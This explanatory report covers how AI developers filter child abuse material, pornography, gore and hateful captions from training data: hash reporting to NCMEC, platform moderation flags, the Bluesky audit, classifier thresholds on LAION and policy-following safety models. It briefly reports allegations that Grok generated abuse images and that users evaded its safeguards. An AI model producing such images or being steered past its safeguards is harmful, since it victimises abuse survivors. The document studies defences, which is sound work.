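In July 2025, NCMEC said it had received 485,000 reports marked as involving generative AI in the first half of the year. The New York Times presented the figures as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a US Senate bill later cited its article. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which says none of them concerned AI-generated material. Riana Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about such reports, points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report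 Statistics* that at least 78% of the supposed AI-generated cases therefore did not involve AI-generated material.

The reports were also of little use to investigators. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they didn't include the file, its hash, or any information about where or how Amazon had found it. Fallon McNulty, who runs the NCMEC service that receives the reports, called them "inactionable" and said other companies' AI-related reports had included details she could pass to the police. Without knowing where an image came from, the police can't trace who posted it or get the original taken down.

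In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the necessary information because the data came from third parties. It said it had set up a separate channel to keep them apart from its more useful reports. It also said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

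An over-inclusive threshold counts two hashes as a match even when they are quite different, so many of the reported files were probably innocent pictures. Amazon has not said what percentage were false positives, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate how much CSAM was in its data. At the end of January 2026, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

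A loose limit makes sense for cleaning a training set, since deleting some innocent pictures along with the illegal ones does almost no harm to the model. It makes much less sense for reporting, because every false match adds work for people looking for real victims. Amazon's AI division filed about 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. A developer could delete everything that matches loosely and state in each report how close the match was, so that NCMEC could start with the closest matches.

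It could also keep the web address of every image it collects, as LAION did, and include that address in the report. Amazon said the data it scanned included material from the public web, but did not explain in its statements why it had no addresses for that material.

NCMEC is redesigning its reporting system to allow more detailed reports, though this will take several years. It told Pfefferkorn that the amount of detail it receives will still depend on what companies choose to report.

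### The lawsuit against xAI

Amazon says it removed the suspect files before training. In a lawsuit filed on 26 August 2026, an anonymous survivor of childhood sexual abuse accuses another developer, xAI, of training its chatbot, Grok, on images of her abuse. She also alleges that Grok then generated new images with her likeness and that xAI used Grok's output as further training data, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). Her lawyers want the federal court in San Jose to treat the case as a class action, which could cover thousands of victims. She seeks compensation and an order that xAI destroy the illegal images it allegedly generated.

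No court has established these allegations. According to the complaint, images of the plaintiff have been on hash lists for a long time. If that is right and the training data included the images as unaltered files, an ordinary hash check would have found them. The allegation about Grok's output raises a different problem, because a newly generated image is not on any list. A developer who trains on its own model's output therefore can't rely on hash matching to keep illegal images out. It would need to block them when the model generates them, or run a classifier on the output before training.

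Press coverage of the case from August and early September mentions no reply from xAI and no ruling. The company, which merged with SpaceX in 2026, responded in November after Oregon and Virginia sued over images that Grok had generated. A spokesperson said that sexual content involving minors "has no place on X or in Grok" and blamed users who had worked to get around its safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The statement describes classifiers that check users' requests and the resulting images, but does not mention training data.

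## Using a platform's own moderation flags

Hash lists cover only illegal images that an analyst has already seen. For legal material such as pornography, gore or spam, a developer who takes data from a social platform can start with the platform's moderation flags. The flags cost the developer little, and the people who set them sometimes knew things about a post that a classifier can't detect from its image. Most platforms keep their moderation records private, so it is hard to find out how many harmful posts the flags miss. Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes its records, and researchers used them for a large audit in 2026.

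### Where flags come from

On Reddit, both the person who posts a picture and the volunteer moderators of the community, or subreddit, can mark it NSFW. Communities have their own rules about what the mark means. *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* (2022) describes a dataset from a Reddit community where people critique one another's photographs. Members must mark NSFW pictures there, but the rules forbid anything "that would be considered pornography", so a marked picture is more likely to be an artistic nude than pornography.

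Large platforms also flag posts automatically. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluesky sends posted images and video frames to Hive, a commercial classifier. Hive returns a score for each of 128 visual classes, such as sexual activity or visible bleeding, and fixed rules turn some of those scores into flags. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 produces a "self-harm" flag.

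User reports bring other posts to moderators' attention. Bluesky and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, both let users report posts. *VLM as Policy* (2025) built a test set of rule-breaking Kuaishou videos from videos with more than 30 reports, videos that over half of the people rating them disliked, and videos with more than 2,000 plays whose comments were over 80% negative. Annotators then decided which rule each video broke. These signals all depend on an audience, so they can miss rule-breaking videos that few people have watched.

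Bluesky runs separate moderation services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with each country's requirements. Users who connect from one of these countries get its service automatically and can't turn it off. Singh and colleagues found 68 flags from the German service, 31 from the Turkish one, 16 from the Brazilian one, and none from the Indian or Russian ones. Bluesky doesn't publish definitions for these flags, and the German service added some of its flags nearly a year after the post appeared. A developer who deletes every post with a national flag applies these countries' rules to the training data of a model that people may use anywhere.

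### What flags are for

Platforms flag posts to control what their users see. By default, Bluesky's app hides posts flagged "porn", "rude" or "spam", puts a warning in front of those flagged "sexual" or "graphic-media", and shows those flagged "nudity" normally, though users can often change these settings. Bluesky's example of "nudity" is an artistic nude, so flagging a life drawing as "nudity" is correct under its rules. A developer who deletes every flagged post would lose that drawing, even if their policy forbids only pornography.

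A wrong or debatable flag also does much less harm on the platform than in a training set. Users can click through a warning, but a model can't learn from a picture that has been deleted. Singh and colleagues grouped flagged posts by content and found that the "graphic-media" flag covered horror-film stills and wrestling as well as photographs of dead and injured civilians in Gaza and Ukraine. One group of posts flagged "self-harm" contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had shared to protest the erasure of slavery from history. The automatic system had apparently mistaken the scars for self-injury.

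Bluesky's "sexual-figurative" flag marks drawings and other art with sexual themes. According to Bluesky's 2024 moderation report, moderators mostly applied it as a correction after users appealed an automatic flag on their artwork. A developer who treats everything with this flag as pornography would delete many drawings whose creators had objected to that classification.

### The Bluesky audit

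Bluesky's main moderation service applied 15.7 million flags to posts in 2025. Singh and colleagues could retrieve the posts for 10.6 million flags. The other posts had disappeared or were on servers the team couldn't reach. "Porn" and "sexual" made up about 90% of the flags they studied.

The researchers used the delay between a post and its flag to work out which flags were automatic. The paper's introduction gives a median delay of 7.1 seconds for "porn", although its detailed results give 5.5. The median for "rude" was 8.4 days. Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" flags by hand.

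To measure precision, two co-authors judged 1,000 flagged posts against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. They considered 837 of the posts harmful, a precision of 0.837.

| Flag | Number in the data | Share judged harmful | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7.36 million | 100% | 5.5 seconds |
| Sexual | 2.24 million | 86% | 6.2 seconds |
| Nudity | 271,000 | 94% | 8.1 seconds |
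| Rude | 220,000 | 51% | 8.4 days |
| Sexual-figurative | 135,000 | 96% | 10.8 days |
| Graphic-media | 94,000 | 80% | 4.9 seconds |
| Intolerant | 38,000 | 67% | 13.0 days |
| Threat | 12,000 | 89% | 10.8 days |
| Self-harm | 10,000 | 92% | 10.2 seconds |

The sample contained about 111 posts from each category, although "porn" flags are about 700 times as common as "self-harm" flags. Weighting each category by its real size raises the precision to about 95%. That figure is better for a developer who plans to delete every post with any of these flags, since most of the deleted posts would be pornography.

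Missing context partly explains the low result for "rude". Almost all of those posts were replies, and the annotators read them without the rest of the conversation. They agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% of replies. Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons that the annotators couldn't see. But training sets often contain posts cut off from their conversations too, so the annotators' view may be closer to what a model would learn from.

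To measure recall, the annotators reviewed a separate random sample of 1,000 posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had flagged 6 of those 27, a recall of 22.2%. Because the estimate is based on only 27 posts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%.

The annotators were also the paper's authors, and another team might have judged some posts differently. Across the 2,000 posts in both samples, the two main annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether a post was harmful. So they applied the policy consistently with each other, but colleagues on one project may interpret a word like "rude" the same way. If they were stricter than Bluesky intends, they would have counted too many misses.

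Most of the harmful posts that Bluesky missed were of kinds that need human judgement. It caught six of the ten posts in the categories it flags automatically (60%) and none of the other 17, which makes 22% overall. The 60% figure is therefore a more useful estimate for someone building an image dataset, but it is based on only ten posts.

The same research group published a benchmark, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), using the same kinds of sample. It also reports that 2.7% of random posts were harmful and that Bluesky had flagged 0.6% of the random posts, all correctly. Those rates imply a recall of 0.22, but the paper's results table gives 0.12. The audit's figure is easier to trust because the underlying counts are available.

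Singh and colleagues also investigated why the automatic system misses images. For each of 336 flagged posts with a single picture, they found the most similar unflagged post among 40 million others. Running Bluesky's published rules on these lookalikes flagged 47 of them, and the annotators judged 36 of the remaining 289 harmful. In 22 of those 36, Hive had given a relevant class a score that was fairly high but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were for classes that Bluesky's rules ignore, such as visible cleavage. Some of those 14 may reflect a disagreement about policy more than a failure of the classifier.

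### What deleting the flagged posts achieves

About 1% of Bluesky's posts have a flag. Suppose a developer exports 1 million posts, of which 10,000 are flagged, and applies the audit's precision and recall:

correct flags = 10,000 × 0.837 ≈ 8,400

harmful posts = 8,370 / 0.222 ≈ 38,000

harmful posts left = 37,700 − 8,370 ≈ 29,300

Deleting the flagged posts leaves 990,000 posts and lowers the harmful share from 3.8% to about 3.0%. It also removes about 1,600 acceptable posts.

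This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two samples. The random sample is a more direct check. Of its 994 unflagged posts, 21 (2.1%) were harmful, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 3.2%. Deleting the flagged posts lowered the harmful share of that sample from 2.7% to 2.1%. By either method, the flags remove less than a quarter of the harmful posts.

The flags do better on visual material alone. Harmful posts in the automatic categories made up 1.0% of the random sample before deletion and 0.4% after. For a developer who mainly wants to keep pornography out of an image generator, the flags are a useful first filter, but they can't replace a classifier.

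### Exporting flags with the data

In the audit, more than half of the "rude" flags arrived over a week after the post appeared. It took 52 days for 95% of all "rude" flags to arrive, 80 days for "intolerant" and 151 days for "sexual-figurative". A developer who waited six months before exporting would therefore catch at least 95% of the flags in every category, apart from those of the national services.

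Waiting also gives the platform time to correct its mistakes. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 post flags that Bluesky later withdrew, most of them from the automatic categories. Bluesky typically withdrew "self-harm" flags 21 hours after the original post, "rude" flags after about two weeks and "spam" flags after more than six weeks. An early export would therefore include mistaken flags as well as missing valid ones.

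Users' choices about whether their content is used for training also change after an export. Pinterest, for example, lets people opt out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pinterest Canvas* that the company regularly retrains its image generator from scratch on data that reflects the latest choices. A developer who updates a dataset for this reason can update the moderation flags at the same time.

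Flags on accounts need checking as well as flags on posts. Bluesky applied 2.4 million account flags in 2025, including 2.0 million that took an account down. Flagging an account puts a warning on everything that account posts, and an export of post flags alone would omit those warnings.

The developer should also record which version of the platform's policy was in force, because a flag can keep its name while the rule behind it changes. Bluesky published the code for its automatic rules in April 2024, but Singh and colleagues couldn't determine whether it still used them. When they ran the published rules on 336 posts that Bluesky had flagged, 25 weren't flagged, possibly because the researchers had a different version of Hive. Without a date and a copy of the definitions, nobody can tell later whether a drop in "nudity" flags came from fewer nude pictures or a looser rule.

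Keeping the reason for each flag lets the developer apply its own policy. With a single "moderated" column, the developer could only keep all flagged posts or delete them all. With the original flags, it could delete "porn", have people review "graphic-media" and keep "nudity". Bluesky's "!takedown" flag is less helpful because it records what the moderators did but not why. *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* describes a similar approach for Reddit's simpler NSFW mark, which its processing script stores in a separate column so that people who use the dataset can filter on it.

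The unflagged posts also need checking, since moderators may have missed harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to show whether the harmful share is nearer 2% or 10%. But it would contain only about 20 harmful posts, so it is an inefficient way to find examples for training a classifier. Majumdar and colleagues instead checked the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar to flagged ones and judged 34.6% of them harmful. This produces about 16 times as many examples for the same effort, though the 34.6% figure can't be used to estimate the harmful share of the whole dataset.

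### How RedCaps used Reddit's flags

Desai and colleagues relied on Reddit's moderation when they built the RedCaps dataset. They chose 350 subreddits by hand, favouring those with many photographs and descriptive titles, such as communities about birds, food or classic cars. They excluded any subreddit that was NSFW or that Reddit had banned or quarantined, and avoided those devoted to pictures of people. They point out that the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, included at least 63,000 documents from banned or quarantined subreddits.

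Choosing subreddits by hand avoided some mistakes that a keyword filter would have made. Reddit has many subreddits with names like "cityporn" and "desertporn", which contain attractive photographs of cities and deserts, and RedCaps includes both.

The team waited at least six months after a post appeared before collecting it, so that its votes could settle. The delay also gave moderators time to act. After the team dropped the posts marked NSFW and cleaned the captions, 13.4 million image-text pairs remained.

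The team ran its NSFW detector only after that. The detector flagged 87,000 images, of which about 1,100 were NSFW, a precision of 1.3%. The team also reviewed 50,000 random images from the finished dataset and found one that was NSFW, which suggests that about 240 remained among 12 million.

By these figures, roughly 1 in 10,000 images was NSFW before the detector ran. The detector wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the acceptable images, but that was about 86,000 images. If it missed 240 NSFW images, its recall was about 82%. But the estimate of 240 is based on a single image, so the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 1,300, and recall could be below 50%.

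*mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents with images, came from an open crawl, so there were far more NSFW images for its detectors to find. The team deleted a whole document if any of its images was flagged as NSFW, which removed 0.5% of the images. In a sample of 1,000 removed images, 63.4% were NSFW, and a sample of 1,000 remaining images contained none. The higher base rate of NSFW images explains part of the difference from RedCaps. The mOSCAR filter was also stricter, flagging an image only if two detectors agreed.

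The detector removed only about 1,100 NSFW images from RedCaps, along with 86,000 acceptable pictures out of 13.4 million. Both the benefit and the loss were small. A developer who starts from carefully moderated communities could have people review the flagged images, or raise the detector's threshold, instead of deleting everything it flags.

Later datasets can inherit a platform's flags without using the platform directly. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes a collection that draws on RedCaps and two other datasets. Its builders counted the earlier removal of NSFW posts as one safeguard and added their own checks, including one that used Google's Gemini.

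### Relying on moderation without seeing the flags

Many dataset builders never receive a platform's flags and instead assume that moderators have already removed the worst material. For *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) downloaded 80 million videos from YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They applied no extra safety filter during collection, on the grounds that these platforms already moderate harmful content. They also extracted and captioned 300 million still frames from the videos, so any unsafe images the platforms missed could end up in ordinary image-text training data.

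*IntReal* (2026), a dataset of documents that mix text and images, relied on a narrower version of this assumption. It removed pictures containing faces from Xiachufang, a Chinese recipe site where users upload most of the content. It did not apply this filter to three wiki-based sources, partly because those sites moderate their content and partly because an article about a famous person needs a portrait.

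The Bluesky results can't show how much violating content YouTube misses. Bluesky hides or labels most adult content but leaves it on the site, whereas *SafeWatch* (2024) reports that explicit sexual videos are not available on YouTube or TikTok. The audit does show that nearly all of a service's flags can be correct even when it misses most of the content that breaks its rules. A team that doesn't run its own filter should at least check a random sample of what it downloaded.

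Relying on a platform's moderation carries an extra risk when the data will train a safety classifier. SafeWatch used borderline videos from TikTok and YouTube, such as people dancing in minimal clothing, as examples of harmless content because people monitor those platforms. This saved a lot of annotation and gave the model difficult harmless examples to learn from. But any harmful video the moderators missed would teach the classifier to make the same mistake.

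A platform's flags can also cover a video's images but not its caption. For the video dataset in *CoVR-2* (2023), researchers used the source's metadata to make sure no videos were marked as mature. They then reviewed about 2,000 captions that a separate word filter had picked out for profanity.

Data that a platform or dataset builder has already cleaned is a poor test of a filter because it contains too few of the items the filter should catch. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) makes this point about YouTube-8M, a large public video dataset whose builders left out sensitive content.

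### Advertising and sensitive posts on commercial platforms

Platform flags are less useful for removing advertising, because platforms generally allow it. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how professional moderators and automatic rules at Kuaishou check advertisements for violations such as misleading marketing, exaggerated claims about income, and exposure of private information. An honest advertisement breaks none of these rules, so a developer who deletes every flagged advertisement will still keep the honest ones.

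Spam flags have a similar limitation. Bluesky defines spam as unwanted, repeated or unrelated actions that bother users, which describes an account's behaviour more than an image's content. Of the 78,077 posts flagged as spam in the audit, 99% were replies and only about 6% had images. A shop's banner posted once on its own page would probably receive no flag. Removing promotional image-text pairs usually requires a separate classifier or rules about the caption.

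Some companies want promotional material in their training data. *Understanding Chinese Video and Language via Contrastive Multimodal Pre-Training* (2021) introduced Alivol-10M, which contains 10.3 million product videos from a large Chinese shopping platform. Its builders required videos and texts to match and excluded illegal content, but the dataset was meant to collect videos presenting products. Pinterest used its shopping catalogue and promoted posts to train its image generator to put realistic backgrounds behind products. Filtering out advertisements would have removed the examples both companies needed.

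Published figures seldom show how much data these companies remove with policy filters. Wang and colleagues report that Pinterest started with over 17 billion "source-compliant" pairs and kept 2.6 billion, removing about 85% through tests of relevance, text quality and image quality. The 17 billion already excludes whatever Pinterest removed to make the sources compliant, and they don't report how much that was.

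*Qilin* (2025) is a dataset for testing search and recommendation systems. It uses data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform where people share notes with pictures, often about products and travel. The researchers aimed to remove clearly unsafe notes and keep as much else as possible. The final dataset has 1.98 million notes and 5.0 million images, but these totals don't show how many notes were unsafe.

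The text dataset in *COIG-CQIA* (2024) draws on several Chinese websites, including Xiaohongshu. Its builders used their own rules to remove advertisements, harmful text and multimedia elements. They say this stage can cut a collection from millions of entries to hundreds of thousands, but they don't break the removals down by reason.

Hello Group, a Chinese social media company, trains its vision-language model on past violations recorded by a platform, which other developers would delete, because the model has to moderate posts. In *Xuanwu*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe one training stage with 2.8 million items. About 646,000 were examples for content moderation, both acceptable and unacceptable, and another 257,000 were spam designed to evade detection.

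## Training a classifier and choosing its threshold

Most images on the open web match no hash list and have no moderation flag, so developers rely on classifiers to decide which ones break their policies. The developer chooses labelled examples that illustrate the policy, trains the classifier on them, and then sets the score above which an image is removed.

### How OpenAI built the filters for DALL·E 2

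OpenAI's 2022 account of its image generator DALL·E 2 still describes the basic method well. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its staff wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't.

A few hundred examples can't cover everything on the web, so OpenAI then used two versions of active learning, which means looking for the images that would improve the classifier most.

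The first method reduced false alarms. OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly every violent or sexual image, along with many harmless ones, and people labelled what it had flagged. If the classifier kept flagging sunbathers, for example, labellers would mark those images as acceptable and the next version would learn not to flag them. Because most of the flagged images were harmless, the labellers also saw fewer disturbing pictures. But they saw only flagged images, so they couldn't find any violations that the classifier had missed.

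In the second version, OpenAI looked for those misses by training hundreds of copies of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and testing each copy on the rest. This showed which violent or sexual images the classifier tended to mistake for harmless ones. A program then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images, and people labelled those too. If the classifier often missed charcoal drawings of nudes, for example, the search would find more charcoal drawings. Because the search starts from labelled examples, it is unlikely to find a kind of violation that nobody has labelled yet.

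For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, because it is easier to train a model on something new later than to remove something it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, or at least 10 million images, most of which didn't break the policy. OpenAI said better filters could recover some of them.

OpenAI tested the filtering by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it. The filter also removed more pictures of women than of men. OpenAI didn't publish the classifiers' precision or recall.

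Its argument about forgetting is a good reason to prefer recall, but it doesn't settle how far to lower the threshold. Each time a developer lowers it, the additional images the filter removes are usually more likely to be harmless than those already removed.

Newer pipelines also use similarity search to check their filters. After filtering the MONET dataset, Aubin and colleagues took a small set of NSFW images, found the 100 most similar images left in the data, and checked them by hand, finding nothing harmful. This is reassuring about images similar to the initial set, but 100 images can't show how many unsafe ones remain among 118.6 million.

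### Classifiers that read a written policy

In a classifier like OpenAI's, the policy exists only in the labels. If the developer later decides to allow medical nudity, people have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier. A vision-language model can instead take the policy as text alongside each image, which in principle lets the developer change the rules by editing that text.

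*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used set of open models that work this way. The default policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, weapons and drugs, and animal cruelty. Each category lists what images "should not" contain and what they "can" contain. A developer can move an item from one list to the other or allow a whole category. For each image, LlavaGuard gives a rating of safe or unsafe, the relevant category, and a written explanation. Under the default policy, LlavaGuard rated a photograph of the September 11 attacks unsafe because the image showed a disaster. The rating changed to safe when the policy allowed disasters.

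The team trained LlavaGuard on fewer than 5,000 labelled examples. They started with an existing collection of morally charged photographs and added images from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100. People labelled the images, and a larger model wrote the explanations. The team then copied some unsafe examples, changed the policy in each copy to allow the image's category, and switched the label to safe. These copies taught the model that the answer depends on the policy as well as the picture.

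On the team's test set, the larger LlavaGuard model had 91% recall and 88% precision. An ordinary image classifier trained on the same data had 76% recall and 67% precision, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 56% recall and 81% precision. The same team wrote the policy and labelled the test images, which gives LlavaGuard an advantage over models trained elsewhere.

These results imply a false positive rate of nearly 10%, which would be far too high for web data, but the test set contained many borderline images. LlavaGuard rated only 1.5% of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs unsafe. It put 36,000 of them in the weapons and drugs category but rated 11,000 of those unsafe. Removing everything it rated unsafe barely affected the overall accuracy of an image-recognition model trained on the rest, but accuracy in the ten classes that lost the most images fell from about 54% to 47%.

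Other teams' tests suggest that these models follow a new policy much less reliably than the default one. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested them on 62 pairs of images under five policies, the most permissive of which allowed every image. Under that policy, the larger LlavaGuard model classified only 49% of the images correctly, and QwenGuard, a model from the same developers, classified 16% correctly. QwenGuard also rated a revolver in a museum unsafe under a policy that explicitly allowed historical displays of firearms.

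The test was small and some of its policies were deliberately strange, but a larger one gave similar results. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models about 265 images, each under several realistic policies, such as one for medical education and one for children. A model got credit only when it judged the same image correctly both under a policy that allowed it and under one that blocked it, so a model that ignores the policy scores zero.

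| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 |

PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, was trained on pairs of this kind, but its accuracy still fell from 86% on policies like those in its training data to 70% on new policies, on which people reached 90%. A developer who edits the policy should therefore test the model on images labelled under the new version before relying on it.

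Song and colleagues labelled their data in a way that would also suit training sets. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed exposed breasts or a medical setting, and a simple program then applied the policy to those facts. A developer who stored such facts could later change many rules without processing the images again.

Well-known classifiers also differ in how much they flag. Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them on the 7.94 million images in an image generator's training data. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, ShieldGemma 1.7%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.4%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 12.8%. Yet in Helff and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3's vision model caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images. The difference may come from the images or from the instructions the two teams gave it. A developer can't assume that a classifier will be as strict on new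 data as it was in someone else's test.

Speed is another limitation. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so 100 million images would take 87 days. Large developers have thousands of chips, but a small classifier that works on CLIP's output needs much less computation.

### What different thresholds do to LAION's data

LAION's NSFW detector is a small classifier of this kind. It calculates an image's unsafe score from the list of numbers CLIP produces for that image. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues report in *Into the LAION's Den* that the detector was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images, and that LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5. The score is useful for ranking images, but a score of 0.45 doesn't necessarily mean a 45% chance that the image is unsafe.

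Dataset builders and developers have used the same detector with very different thresholds:

| Use | Removes images scoring above | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.1 | Not reported |
| Re-LAION-5B, safer version | 0.45 | 3.044% |
| Re-LAION-5B, research version | 0.95, if the text also contains suspicious keywords | 1.121% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, final training | 0.98 | Not reported |

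LAION had a different aim for each version of Re-LAION-5B. For the research version, it wanted to remove anything that might be CSAM while keeping most legal material. It chose a threshold of 0.95 because most of the known CSAM matches scored above 0.99 and, it said, none scored below 0.95. But according to LAION's own log, 92 suspected images from Stanford's investigation scored below 0.95. LAION had hashes for those, so it didn't need the threshold to find them, but unknown illegal images could have low scores too. The known matches may have scored so high partly because Stanford searched mainly among the entries most likely to be illegal.

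The rule removes a pair only if it has both a high score and a suspicious keyword. This keeps many legal images but can miss an illegal image with an innocuous caption. The rule removed about 65 million pairs.

For the safer version, LAION looked at images with different scores and chose 0.45 because it seemed to remove most of the NSFW material. This raised the number of removed pairs to about 176 million. LAION didn't publish the precision or recall at either threshold, so these totals don't show how many of the removed images were acceptable.

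Stability AI used a much stricter threshold of 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He was concerned that people would use a model trained on both to make abuse images. He also made the same argument as OpenAI about forgetting. Some users accused the company of censorship.

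Users also complained that the new model was worse at generating people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings, interiors and wildlife had improved. The company released version 2.1 within weeks, with a filter that it said still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives.

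According to the model's description, reproduced on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, Stability AI trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the threshold at 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with it at 0.98. The second stage brought back nearly everything the strict filter had removed, except the highest-scoring images. LAION later judged that removing most NSFW images required a threshold of 0.45, so some of the returning images were probably NSFW.

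Version 2.1 also had more training than version 2.0, so comparing the two releases doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Version 2.0 had also introduced a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's description. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reports that Mostaque attributed the model's reduced ability to imitate certain artists and generate celebrities to this change, not the filter. The filter better explains the general shortage of people, since Stability AI could see what it had removed.

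Developers still use LAION's scores. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image generators, removed images scoring 0.2 or more from LAION-Pop, a smaller selection from LAION-5B. This left over 90% of the images, which the researchers considered a good compromise between safety and keeping data. The same threshold could remove a much larger share of a collection of fashion photographs, or almost nothing from a collection of maps.

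### Hateful captions on harmless images

LAION's detector scores images without using their captions, so it will give a low score to an ordinary photograph of a woman at a bus stop even if the caption threatens to rape her. An image generator trained on the pair could learn to connect the threat with pictures of women.

Birhane and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran 12.8 million captions from the English part of LAION-5B through a language classifier trained to detect racism and misogyny, then compared the results with the NSFW scores of the images.

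Among pairs whose image scored 0.5 or more, about 6.3% had a caption that the classifier considered probably hateful. Among the pairs that would pass the filter, the figure was 0.24%. Hateful captions are therefore about 26 times as common among the flagged images, but there are far more unflagged images. If the detector flags 3% of images, as Schuhmann and colleagues reported for LAION-5B as a whole, 1 million pairs would contain:

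flagged: 30,000 × 6.25% ≈ 1,900 hateful captions

unflagged: 970,000 × 0.24% ≈ 2,300 hateful captions

By this estimate, the image filter would leave more than half of the hateful captions in the data. When the researchers looked through examples by hand, they found inoffensive images with captions describing sexual violence against women.

The true number of hateful captions is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how often the language classifier was right on them. One caption it scored as 90% likely to be hateful was a political headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that is hateful or ordinary political argument. When only a few captions in a thousand are flagged, even a low false positive rate could account for many of them.

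Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering both images and text. They also want dataset builders to publish the raw scores instead of a safe or unsafe tag, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories can use a stricter threshold than someone training one to make stock photographs.

Filtering images and captions separately misses some hateful combinations. A photograph of a crowd outside a mosque is harmless, and so is the caption "time to call pest control", but together they are hateful. Only a classifier that considers the image and the caption together can detect this.

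In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) applied separate filters to the 558,000 image-text pairs used in the first stage of training LLaVA, an open vision-language model. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images. Command R+, a language model, checked LlavaGuard's written explanations and confirmed 7,111 of the flags. Toxic-BERT, a classifier for abusive text, flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence.

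The team removed 7,531 pairs, or 1.3% of the data, counting pairs flagged by both methods once. Only the caption filter flagged 420 of these, so an image-only filter would have left them in.

The second check was limited because Command R+ wasn't given the images. It could reject an explanation that described something harmless, but it couldn't detect when LlavaGuard had mistaken a toy gun for a real one. The team didn't report a hand-checked sample of the removed pairs or train a new model on the cleaned data. The study therefore shows how to combine the filters, but not how many of the removed pairs were harmful or whether removing them made LLaVA safer.

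### Choosing a threshold for each category

The method below is a better way to set a threshold than copying someone else's or choosing one by eye. It needs a few thousand labelled images for each category.

The developer first decides how many acceptable images it would give up to remove one that breaks the policy. This number, k, might be 20 for sexual content in a general image generator, but only 2 for violence if the model needs to understand news photographs.

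The next step is to run the classifier on all the data and divide the images into bands by score. People then label a random sample from each band without seeing the scores. A random sample of the whole dataset would be less useful because it would contain very few unsafe images. The example below uses invented figures for sexual content in 100 million images.

| Score | Images | Labelled | Unsafe in sample | Estimated unsafe images |
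|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 90 million | 5,000 | 1 | 18,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.45 | 7 million | 1,000 | 10 | 70,000 |
| 0.45 to 0.95 | 2 million | 1,000 | 300 | 600,000 |
| Above 0.95 | 1 million | 1,000 | 900 | 900,000 |

If s is the share of images in a band that are unsafe, removing the band discards (1 − s)/s acceptable images for every unsafe one. The developer should remove bands from the highest down, stopping before the first band where this ratio exceeds k.

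In the top band, above 0.95, the filter removes 0.1 acceptable images for each unsafe one. The ratio rises to 2.3 in the band from 0.45 to 0.95, and to 99 in the band from 0.1 to 0.45. With k at 20, the developer should therefore set the threshold at 0.45. A developer who cares much more about recall, with k at 200, would choose 0.1. If the violence classifier produced the same figures, a k of 2 would put its threshold at 0.95.

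The same sample shows what each threshold would achieve:

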